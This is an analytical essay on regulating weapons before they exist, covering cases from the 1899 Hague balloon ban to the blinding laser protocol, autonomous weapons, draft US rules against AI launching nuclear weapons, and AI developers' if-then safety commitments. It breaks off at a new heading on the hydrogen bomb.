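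The ban expired in 1905, and nobody seems to have broken it. By the time a second conference met in 1907, steerable airships existed and France led the world in military aviation. Only 27 of the 44 states adopted a renewed ban. They included Britain and the United States, which had hardly any military aircraft, but not France, Germany, Russia, Italy or Japan. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed from the air in the First World War. The renewed declaration was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so the United States and China are still formally parties, although the US War Department announced in 1942 that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

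In 1907 the conference accepted a different rule, proposed by France, that added the words "by any means whatsoever" to an existing ban on bombarding undefended towns. A rule like this doesn't go out of date when someone invents a new aircraft, because it is based on the target rather than the machine. But the ban protected few cities in the Second World War, since an attacker could call almost any city defended.

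The 1899 conference also prohibited projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody had such a shell in practical use, so the delegates would be voting in ignorance. Russia made much the same objection about autonomous weapons in 2017. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. The 1899 delegates had foreseen gas weapons but prohibited only one way of delivering them.

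### Orbit, the seabed and the weather

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The technology was close, since both superpowers could launch satellites and had set off nuclear explosions at very high altitude. But their generals had little use for an orbiting bomb, which is over its target only at certain times and is hard to maintain. Missiles on land and in submarines could already reach the same targets, and the treaty did not ban them even though their warheads pass through space.

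The Soviet Union soon tested the limits of the treaty's wording. From the late 1960s until 1983 it fielded a missile designed to put its warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit. The United States decided that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not make a full orbit and the test flights had carried no nuclear weapon. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since 1967. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry one. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty may now face its first serious test, because a state may for the first time want a weapon that it bans.

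The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states to fix nuclear weapons to the sea floor more than 12 miles from the coast, which no state had done. The Soviet Union had first proposed ending all military use of the seabed, but the United States refused, partly because it kept listening devices there to track submarines. The final text allowed both the devices and the submarines. Missiles fixed to the seabed would have lacked the mobility of submarine missiles, and no state is known to have installed any.

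The 1977 convention on environmental modification followed some real use of weather modification in war. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircrews seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping that rain would wash out North Vietnam's supply route. The negotiators also considered artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which nobody knew how to make. They prohibited hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and recorded that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. A short, local downpour over a supply road might therefore be lawful. Nobody has shown that a party broke the convention, but this is weak evidence that it restrains anyone, since armies still can't cause an earthquake or steer a hurricane.

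### Blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most useful of these cases, because the weapon worked and was almost on sale. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is a history of the protocol by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations.

By 1986 armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. That year Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference, which governments attend, to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected. Most others knew nothing of the research and thought the weapons were "science-fiction", so the conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

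The ICRC then began to watch the military press, found signs that the weapons were real, and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists and eye doctors studied what a beam does to the retina. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a rule said it was better to be blinded than killed. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. Participants disagreed about whether existing law prohibited deliberate blinding, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule.

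Their governments were less interested. The CCW review conference that states began preparing in 1993 was meant to strengthen the rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for a new protocol. Support grew as the ICRC lobbied ministries and published a brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour. Only the United States opposed any protocol at all. That year, Human Rights Watch reported that US military lawyers had concluded that intentionally blinding soldiers was lawful.

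Two products then came close to the market. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, promising in a leaflet to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its main purpose was to find and jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks this apparent bad news helped the campaign by "eliminating a certain indifference" in ministries that had expected such weapons in the distant future, if at all.

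American policy changed over the same months. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen had begun writing to the administration in December 1994. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some of them dormant, and the publicity prompted a high-level Pentagon study. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress signed another letter. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations against them. He also called other military lasers "absolutely vital". China had not said whether it would support a protocol, but at the first session it agreed to negotiate. The chairman set aside four half-days for the subject, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, although the talks on landmines,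 its main business, broke down.

The protocol prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. The phrase came from Perry's policy. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC therefore persuaded delegates to add that blinding need only be one of the weapon's combat functions. The protocol bars states from transferring such weapons but not from making them. Ten states wanted to prohibit production too, but four objected that this would require verification, for which there was no time.

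Much of the rest of the protocol protects the use of other lasers. Britain and the United States worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge. The protocol therefore places the duty on states, which must train their forces and take "all feasible precautions", and it exempts incidental blinding. The exemption includes lasers aimed at optical equipment, which could have been a large loophole. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser aimed at binoculars does nothing to the binoculars but blinds whoever is holding them, and argues that such blinding would be deliberate and so not exempt.

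States have shown more restraint than the wording requires. In October 1995 the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, although the exemption for optical equipment might have covered it. Norinco also appeared to have withdrawn its product. Twenty years later, no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict, according to Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015).

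The claim that states banned blinding laser weapons before anyone used them is nearly true. Britain put lasers for dazzling pilots on warships in the early 1980s. The United States sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) repeats the ICRC's account of an American soldier in that war who was blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder. The ICRC counted the soldier among the first victims of a blinding laser weapon, but a flash alone does not show whether the Iraqi device was a weapon or another rangefinder.

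### The viability window

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 article on the ICRC's law blog, the researcher Neil Renic draws on this history to argue that campaigners have their best opportunity in the viability window, when states expect a battle-ready weapon soon. (The blog's posts do not state the ICRC's position.) Renic accepts both halves of Collingridge's dilemma and still favours regulation before first use, but thinks campaigners can also be too early. In the viability window, he argues, the danger is concrete enough to worry governments that used to ignore it, and the prospect of everyone rushing to buy the weapon gives campaigners a new argument. He thinks a treaty adopted then would help to stigmatise autonomous weapons even if the United States and Russia refused to join.

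The laser case supports this only in part, because imminence seems to have sped up a process that had taken nine years to prepare. The 25 countries had declared their support in January 1995, before Norinco's leaflet appeared, and the first letters from Congress came even earlier. The experts had finished their work in 1991, and a draft text was ready. If the two products had appeared in 1986, they would probably have caused alarm, but delegates would have had no agreed medical facts and no draft to vote on.

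The balloon ban suggests that imminence can also make a weapon harder to restrict. In 1899, when bombing from the air was impractical, states agreed to prohibit it. In 1907, when it was imminent, the leading air powers refused. As a weapon gets closer to use, it becomes more alarming to those who fear it but also more attractive to those about to own it. Imminence helped with lasers because the main obstacle was indifference and the one open opponent, the United States, decided it could do without the weapon.

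Autonomous weapons have since come into use without a treaty to restrict them. Indifference was not the main obstacle, because most states at the CCW talks already wanted a binding instrument by 2017, and greater urgency among them could not have removed their opponents' veto.

It was also hard to tell whether there was still time to restrict autonomous weapons before they were used. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Sauer (2016) wrote that only precursors and demonstrators existed. Four years later, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) counted Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, as fully autonomous. Harpy had been in service since long before either article. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but it did not establish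 whether the drones had chosen their targets themselves. Laser weapons were marketed with a sales leaflet, but an armed drone can become autonomous through a software update, and outsiders may learn of it years later or not at all.

Renic warns that the window may not be enough because the military benefits may prove too great, and asks whether the decisive moment is when a weapon goes on sale or when armies expect to use it. But a rule that depends on acting at the right moment is a poor plan for any weapon whose arrival nobody can see, such as a computer program with authority to launch nuclear missiles, which no company would exhibit at an arms fair.

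### Comparing the cases

| Weapon and date of rule | Stage when states agreed | Military value at the time | Ease of definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Tried and abandoned; airships in development | Very low, but rising | Fairly easy | Held for five years; main air powers refused to renew it |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Idea | Unknown | Easy, but too narrow | Collapsed in 1915 |
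| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Feasible, not fielded | Low, because missiles did the job | Easy | Held so far |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Idea | Low, because submarines did the job | Easy | Held |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Cloud seeding used; the rest an idea | Low or unknown | Hard | No proven breach, but little to test it |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Close to sale | Moderate, with substitutes | Fairly easy | Held |
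| Autonomous weapons, no treaty | Some in use before talks began | High | Hard | No binding rule by November 2026 |

Military value explains the results better than the stage at which states acted. States agreed to restrict both gas shells and seabed missiles when these were only ideas, but the rule on gas shells collapsed while the rule on seabed missiles held.

### Whether armies gave up anything they wanted

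Royse concluded from the Hague conferences that no state in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. Conferences could abolish poison, which endangered the army using it, and free balloons, which drifted with the wind, but they could not restrict torpedoes or artillery. In 1856 the United States refused to give up privateers, private ships licensed to attack enemy trade, because its navy was small and it might need them.

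Crootof's 2015 article updates the objection. Drawing on Crootof's own study of weapons bans and one by the legal scholar Sean Watts, it lists twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, that armies have other means to the same end, that no force has yet adopted it, and that others can identify violations. Blinding lasers met most of the conditions. In particular, an army that may not blind enemy soldiers permanently can still dazzle them temporarily. Crootof finds that autonomous weapons clearly meet only one condition, the engagement of civil society, and compares them to crossbows and submarines, which states tried and failed to ban.

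This is a strong objection, but Royse's version of it does not rule out restrictions on effective weapons. Even if states give up a weapon only when doing so does not disadvantage them, rivals can give it up together. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which neither considered useless. The agreement lasted until 2019.

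A leading power may even have the most to gain from suppressing a new weapon. According to a naval officer's introduction to Royse's book, the British government paid the American inventor Robert Fulton in 1804 to develop underwater bombs. Earl St Vincent, a British admiral, thought the project foolish because it supported a kind of war "which they who commanded the seas did not want". Cheap drones that can sink expensive ships might one day give the United States a similar reason to want limits. However, when Britain tried to outlaw the submarine after the First World War, the weaker naval powers would not agree.

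The value of a weapon is also hard to know in advance. The US Army wanted its rifle-mounted laser enough to develop and test it, so the ban did require giving something up. In each case where a rule succeeded, militaries had another way to do most of the job. They could use submarines instead of seabed missiles, ordinary missiles instead of orbiting bombs, and dazzlers and rifles instead of blinding lasers.

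By this test, an early rule's chances depend on which use of AI it prohibits. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has good prospects, because human crews can do the job. A ban on every drone that finds its own target has poor prospects, because jamming has made remote control, the obvious substitute, unreliable. A ban on machines that choose targets among people in towns falls in between, because armies can use soldiers and piloted drones instead but may find them too slow or too vulnerable.

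A rule also achieves less when the weapon it restricts has little military value. Such a rule can be worth adopting even against an unlikely danger, because armies give up little by accepting it, but it prevents hardly any harm if no army would have built the weapon anyway. The seabed treaty may be an example. The laser protocol probably did more, because it stopped two products that were nearly on sale.

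### How far the laser analogy goes

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recommends the blinding laser protocol as a model for autonomous weapons. It concedes that blinding lasers would not have been a "groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons could revolutionise it, and argues that this difference makes an early ban more pressing. The difference may make a ban more necessary, but it is also a reason to expect more resistance. Sauer, who supported a ban, wrote that the comparison "carries only so far" because autonomy matters more to armies and relies on research that universities and companies are doing anyway.

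Rosert and Sauer, who want a binding rule on autonomous weapons, make the most detailed case against copying the laser campaign. A blinding laser is a kind of weapon, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Campaigners against lasers could also appeal to the cruelty of blinding, since everyone could imagine being blind, but autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. The laser protocol rests on the rule against unnecessary suffering, which autonomous weapons need not break. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have instead relied on the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, which better technology could make false.

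They recommend that campaigners argue from human dignity and ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons. They would also rather challenge the CCW's habit of deciding by consensus than move to another forum, and they say the convention does not strictly require consensus.

The contrast between a weapon and a function is a little too sharp. In 1995, negotiators prohibited lasers for one purpose, permanent blinding, and still allowed them for rangefinding and bomb guidance, although a rangefinder can blind people too. The Pentagon's lawyers had to decide whether a laser built to jam optical equipment was also built to blind. States could treat autonomy the same way, by prohibiting its use against people and still allowing it in missile defence. Sauer mentioned a similar possibility in 2016, a rule that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only equipment.

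A similar rule for drones would be harder to check, because an inspector can measure a laser's power but may not be able to tell from outside what a drone's software will attack. Armies also had no great need to blind anyone, while some already want drones that can attack soldiers after losing contact with their pilots. The protocol on blinding lasers is a good model for drafting a narrow rule, but it gives much less reason to expect that states will accept one.

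## Rules that suit an uncertain danger

Before states know how dangerous a weapon will be, they can agree to ban it, hold off on it for a few years, act if a particular event occurs, settle the general aim now and the limits later, or start collecting evidence. These options address different halves of Collingridge's dilemma.

| Design | What states settle now | What they leave for later | What it eases |
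|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with an expiry date | Nobody uses the weapon for a fixed period | Whether to renew | Too little information; it also delays entrenchment |
| Trigger rule | A restriction, and the event that brings it into force | Whether the event has happened | Both problems, if outsiders can see the event |
| Framework treaty | Aims, meetings and voting rules | Specific limits, in protocols | Too little information |
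| Human control rule | Which decisions people must make | How machines may help them | Too little information |
| Duties to test and report | What armies must record | Any limit on the weapon | Too little information |

### Moratoria and the last day

A moratorium gives states time to learn about a weapon before armies come to depend on it, but problems usually arise when it ends. The 1899 balloon ban lapsed just as aircraft were becoming useful. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and within two months it had set off the largest bomb ever tested. The one-year ban on exporting anti-personnel mines that the US Congress adopted in 1992 worked better. Congress extended it, other states copied it, and a treaty banning the mines followed in 1997. But the United States had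 little to lose from giving up those exports.

A lot depends on what happens if states can't agree on the last day. In the earlier worked example, an early rule cost 10 and averted 60 percent of a harm of 1,000 that had a 10 percent chance of being real, for a total expected cost of 50. Suppose that states pay only 2 of the 10 during a moratorium, learn the truth just before it ends, and pay the other 8 if they renew it. Let r be the chance that they manage to renew it when the danger is real. If they fail, they suffer the whole harm. The expected cost is then

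2 + 0.1 × [r(8 + 400) + (1 − r) × 1,000] = 102 − 59.2r.

If renewal is certain, the moratorium has an expected loss of 42.8, compared with 50 for a permanent rule. If the chance of renewal, r, is below about 88 percent, the moratorium is worse than the permanent rule, and at an even chance its expected loss is 72.4. If the restriction instead continues unless everyone agrees to end it, the worst outcome is that states never remove an unnecessary rule, and the expected loss is then 50, the same as for a permanent rule. So when the possible harm is large compared with the burden of the rule, a review date is much safer than an expiry date. Unfortunately, governments are more willing to sign a promise that ends by itself.

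### Triggers that somebody can see

A trigger rule places very little burden on states until the stated event happens. But if states have to agree that the event has happened, they have only postponed the negotiation.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback. A participant that thought Iran was in serious breach could notify the UN Security Council. Sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A veto would therefore restore the sanctions, whereas normally it could have blocked them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The procedure worked as written, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

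A weapons treaty could copy this by letting a few parties start the process and requiring everyone's agreement to stop it. Choosing the event is harder. "A drone that can select human targets" describes the danger well, but outsiders may not notice when one appears. The events they can see, such as a government's announcement or wreckage from an attack, tend to come after an army has invested in the weapon. A treaty could help outsiders learn of the weapon sooner by requiring states to declare certain tests, if states were willing to accept that.

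### Frameworks, human control and reporting

The CCW is itself a framework treaty, but any party can block a new protocol. The ozone treaties have a better procedure. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on particular chemicals and lets a two-thirds majority tighten those limits, even for parties that vote against the change. The parties have generally agreed without voting, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

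Few governments would accept a majority vote on which weapons they may own, but they might accept one on smaller matters, such as what an accident report must contain or how to test a targeting program. A military framework would then solve much of the information problem but little of the power problem.

A rule requiring human control doesn't go out of date when engineers change the machine, but armies can comply with it in name only. Nobody can tell whether an operator's approval was a real decision without knowing how long the operator had to decide and what was on the screen, so the rule needs a second one requiring armies to report both.

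Reporting rules fail when people keep quiet. American pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. A soldier who reports a bad strike has less protection and may be describing a war crime. Reporting also doesn't give anyone the power to withdraw the weapon, however complete the reports are.

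### A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons

States have gone furthest in agreeing on a danger that nobody has yet created, that of AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use, as ExecutiveGov reports. The following year, members of Congress from both parties introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* to make this law. The bill's text, in the AGORA database of AI laws, also states that AI should not make any decision to launch. Congress did not pass it. A later provision, summarised by AGORA, makes it US policy that the president's nuclear decisions continue to require "positive human actions", which is a statement of principle rather than a prohibition.

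In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control, provide for inspections or bind either government's successors. It still matters somewhat, because China had been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with the United States at all.

Agreement at the UN has been less complete. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next month. The United States and Russia voted against it. Opposing the resolution did not necessarily contradict the Lima statement, because the resolution covered more than the decision to launch. It also covered the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry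 their orders, and it urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on human control of those systems.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee returned to the narrow version in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would forbid the Secretary of Defense to use AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed a similar ban in a separate bill in March. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary, argues that the law must "anticipate future trends" and that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". If so, lawmakers have no reason to wait for tests of those merits before banning AI from these decisions.

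A rule that keeps nuclear launch decisions in human hands attracts much wider support than any rule on autonomous weapons, partly because the harm would be enormous and human crews can do the job. Most leaders would also want the rule for their own forces even if their rivals cheated, so verification matters much less. A president who follows it is protected against a software error at home, whatever Russia or China does. An army that gives up autonomous drones gains no such protection and may lose battles to an enemy that keeps them. Leaders also rarely want to hand their greatest power to a machine. The exception is a government so afraid of losing its leaders in a surprise attack that it wants automatic retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did when it built Perimeter.

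Support is less wide for rules that also cover the steps before the decision. The HALO Act, another American proposal, quoted in The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, would keep a human in the chain for the launch and for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The committee's draft does not cover actions that inform the decisions. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft also omits a ban on AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier.

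These omissions matter because a president might have only minutes to decide. If software reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, a person still makes the decision, but the software may have determined it. Armed forces also have reasons to want AI here, since it might spot a false alarm that tired officers miss. The draft therefore prohibits what hardly anyone wants to do and does not restrict the use of AI that is more likely to cause a mistaken launch. It is still worth passing, because it requires states to give up almost nothing and would make it harder for a future government to change its mind quietly. But it is a poor guide to how states will behave when a restriction makes them give up something they want.

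### Where the bill stands

The ban does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. A motion to start debate on the Senate bill needed 60 votes and failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate's leaders withdrew the motion on 23 July (BillTrack50). The House of Representatives had by then passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

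The Senate version had not moved past committee as of mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending summary, *Defense, 2027*, which seems to date from November, still refers to the bill by its Senate number rather than as a public law.

Congress passes a defence bill every year, often in December, so some version will probably become law. The nuclear clause is less certain to be included, because the two chambers will have to agree on one text.

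### What else the Senate draft would do

The nuclear ban takes up one line of a long section on autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Most of that section is process rules. The Arms Control Association traces the section largely to a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority had accepted the section by 10 June.

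The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the Pentagon already uses but has never clearly defined. The committee tries to make the phrase more specific by requiring that, as far as practicable, a weapon let operators supervise it, intervene in or stop an attack, and take manual control if an enemy jams the weapon. The weapon must also keep records of how it selected its targets and what its operators did, so that investigators can examine an attack afterwards.

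Several of these duties apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a drone with no radio link and then argue that intervention during an attack is not appropriate for that design. Another clause, which lacks that qualification, requires a way to deactivate a system that behaves illegally or unexpectedly, so the Pentagon's lawyers could choose between readings. They could also argue about the definition, under which a weapon is not autonomous merely because it homes in on a "target class" that a person chose before launch. On a generous reading, a drone sent to find and destroy any tank in an area would fall outside the rules. But the list of exceptions exempts homing weapons only if a person picked the individual target and the weapon does not have to choose among several.

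Officials would review each weapon before development and again before its release to troops, and each approval would last three years. Testers would have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, look for unplanned behaviour, and test again after significant changes. Weapons that pose little risk to life would get lighter tests. Mines, missile defences supervised by a crew, and several other categories would be exempt from most of these requirements. Diplomats find such exceptions difficult to write, and the committee has written them for only one country.

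The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of malfunctions, near misses and cases in which a system chose a target against its commander's intent, even if it never fired. This is the most useful part of the draft, because it would collect evidence before anyone dies. The draft models the record on aviation reporting and lets operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal. But the Pentagon would run the record itself, and classification rules would govern what could be released. Congress would get an annual report. The testing duties would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

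The draft describes the whole section as "temporary in nature", until the technologies "mature to the point of requiring less direct oversight". This resembles a trigger rule in reverse, since the restrictions are meant to end when a capability arrives. The draft gives no test of maturity and doesn't say who would judge it, so the restrictions would probably stay in force until Congress repealed the section. But the wording would give every manufacturer an argument for repeal. The draft also says that nothing in the section prevents the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war, which is when armies are most tempted to skip tests.

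The same bill promotes the weapons it regulates. Under it, Pentagon policy would be to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, and the armed forces would have to write a joint doctrine for autonomous warfare, covering drone swarms and fully autonomous units. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists a new robotics command and the use of AI agents "at scale and speed" among the bill's aims. More weapons and better tests are compatible aims, but in Collingridge's terms the bill would ease the information problem while making the power problem worse, because commanders will have planned around the weapons by the time the repository holds ten years of the incidents they caused.

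Supporters of stricter limits want more. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) wrote in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in protecting civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to use the bill to create robust safeguards.

### A directive that its owner can rewrite

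Much of the draft would turn Pentagon Directive 3000.09 into law. Under the 2023 version, senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. They check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon has had realistic tests, and that it will stop or prompt its operators for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the limits they set. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

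The directive is weak as an advance commitment because the department that made it can change it. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No new version was public by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report based on one in the Washington Post. The delay could reflect disagreement among officials or just slow work.

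The committee approved its draft five days after the president signed the memorandum. If Congress passed the draft, the reviews and the incident repository would be in statute, and a new directive could not remove them. A separate section on human responsibility would be easier to weaken, because it requires weapons to comply with the directive "or any successor directive". A looser directive would automatically loosen that duty.

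### Whether advance promises hold

A rule adopted early is useful only if states still follow it once the weapon arrives, and their record on this is mixed. In the 1930s, when nobody was sure how much submarines would matter in the next war, the main naval powers found it easy to promise that their submarines would not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. But the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

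AI companies have recently tried something similar. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described "if-then commitments" in the paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would need to keep users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model. Karnofsky hoped that people who disagree about whether such a capability is coming could still agree on what to do if it came, since those who think it never will should expect the promise to place no burden on developers.

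This is a trigger rule that a company applies to itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had adopted one in 2023. (Karnofsky is married to its president and later joined the company.) Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. In May 2025 it kept to the policy when the burden of doing so was manageable. It could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections.

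In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. The company also argued that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that no single company could provide the strongest safeguards, such as security against a determined foreign state. In its new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised regular public reports on risk and kept a much narrower promise to delay if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

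Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would alarm people. A harsher criticism is that competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when rivals are not pausing, so a company that withdraws it because of competition does so in the one situation it was meant for.

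Kaplan may be right that the world would be no safer if a careful developer stopped and careless ones caught up. But that is an argument against making the promise alone in the first place, and governments and the public had been told they could rely on it. The complaint about unclear tests is more instructive, because it applies to any trigger. A threshold that looks precise years in advance can prove vague when a real model gets near it, and the organisation that has to judge whether the model has crossed it is the one that would lose by deciding that it has.

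Anthropic kept a different limit in the same week. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI quickly reached a deal with the Pentagon and said its own agreement contained similar limits. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing certain uses, whereas it might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused. The refusal also did little to limit what the Pentagon could get from other developers.

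States that unilaterally promised not to field a weapon would face the same pressure, and probably more, because a rival's advantage could make them lose a war. An if-then commitment for autonomous weapons would be more likely to hold if several rivals made it together, the trigger were an event none of them could plausibly deny, and any one of them could invoke it without the others' consent. A promise about nuclear launch depends less on these conditions, because a state has its own reasons to keep it.

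## What debate can achieve before a capability exists

Governments that aren't ready to promise anything about a future weapon can still debate it in hearings, in the press, at scientific meetings and in informal talks with other states. Unlike a treaty or a law, debate binds nobody and takes few resources, and people can change their minds afterwards without anyone's consent. Debate is also one way to find out what there would be to regulate, so not knowing this yet is a weak objection to starting one.

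Early debate can do harm that is hard to undo. If a government's proposal reveals useful information to an enemy, withdrawing the proposal won't undo the disclosure. Politicians may also find it hard to abandon a position they have taken in public, which is partly why Anderson and Waxman wanted early talks to be informal.

### How early debate might help

Debate can bring out facts and disagreements. An official who describes a weapon in secret hears only from critics with a security clearance, but a public claim also reaches engineers who have reasons to look for the flaw. For example, Popular Science's 2015 column *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* imagines a country that tries to avoid killing people by building drones that attack only other drones. A swarm of them finds enemy drones in a crowd, reacts faster than any operator could, and explodes among the civilians. The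 scenario shows, without anyone having to build the swarm, that a rule allowing attacks only on equipment would not always protect people.

Early debate can also help settle terms. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Two years later academics were citing it often, but Heather Roff told the magazine that people liked the sound of it without knowing what it meant. Roff was building a database of semi-automated weapons, starting with those of the five countries that trade the most arms, to work out what a ban might cover. She and Article 36 had a one-year grant of $104,000 for the research, a tiny sum by military standards. The phrase gave campaigners a common aim, but states still dispute it.

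Early debate can also produce draft rules before they are needed. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments act when a crisis draws attention to a problem, and then tend to choose from proposals that specialists have already worked out. The blinding laser protocol fits this account, since a draft existed before the two products came close to the market. As the earlier worked example showed, such preparation can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely.

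Debate may stigmatize a use of a weapon before anyone depends on it. If officers, engineers and investors expect a weapon to disgrace its owner, fewer of them will build careers on it or invest in it, so fewer will later have a reason to defend it. Stigma is harder to create when a weapon has not yet hurt anyone. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have had to rely on films and analogies because they lacked the photographs of victims that campaigners against landmines could show.

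Finally, debate gives citizens a say before officials decide for them. Citizens pay for the weapon and may have to fight alongside it or live with the enemy's copy. Having a say has some value even if it doesn't change the decision, but much less once the money is spent. The people a weapon is most likely to harm often live in another country, and a national debate usually leaves them out.

The Popular Science columnist had once called the campaign for a ban a waste of time and resources, arguing that no military would want a weapon that might attack its own troops. By 2015 the columnist found that view embarrassing, partly because of research like Roff's. The column concludes that there is "no harm in banning autonomous weapons", but this doesn't follow, because a good reason to start a debate early is not a reason for it to end in a ban.

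### The hydrogen bomb

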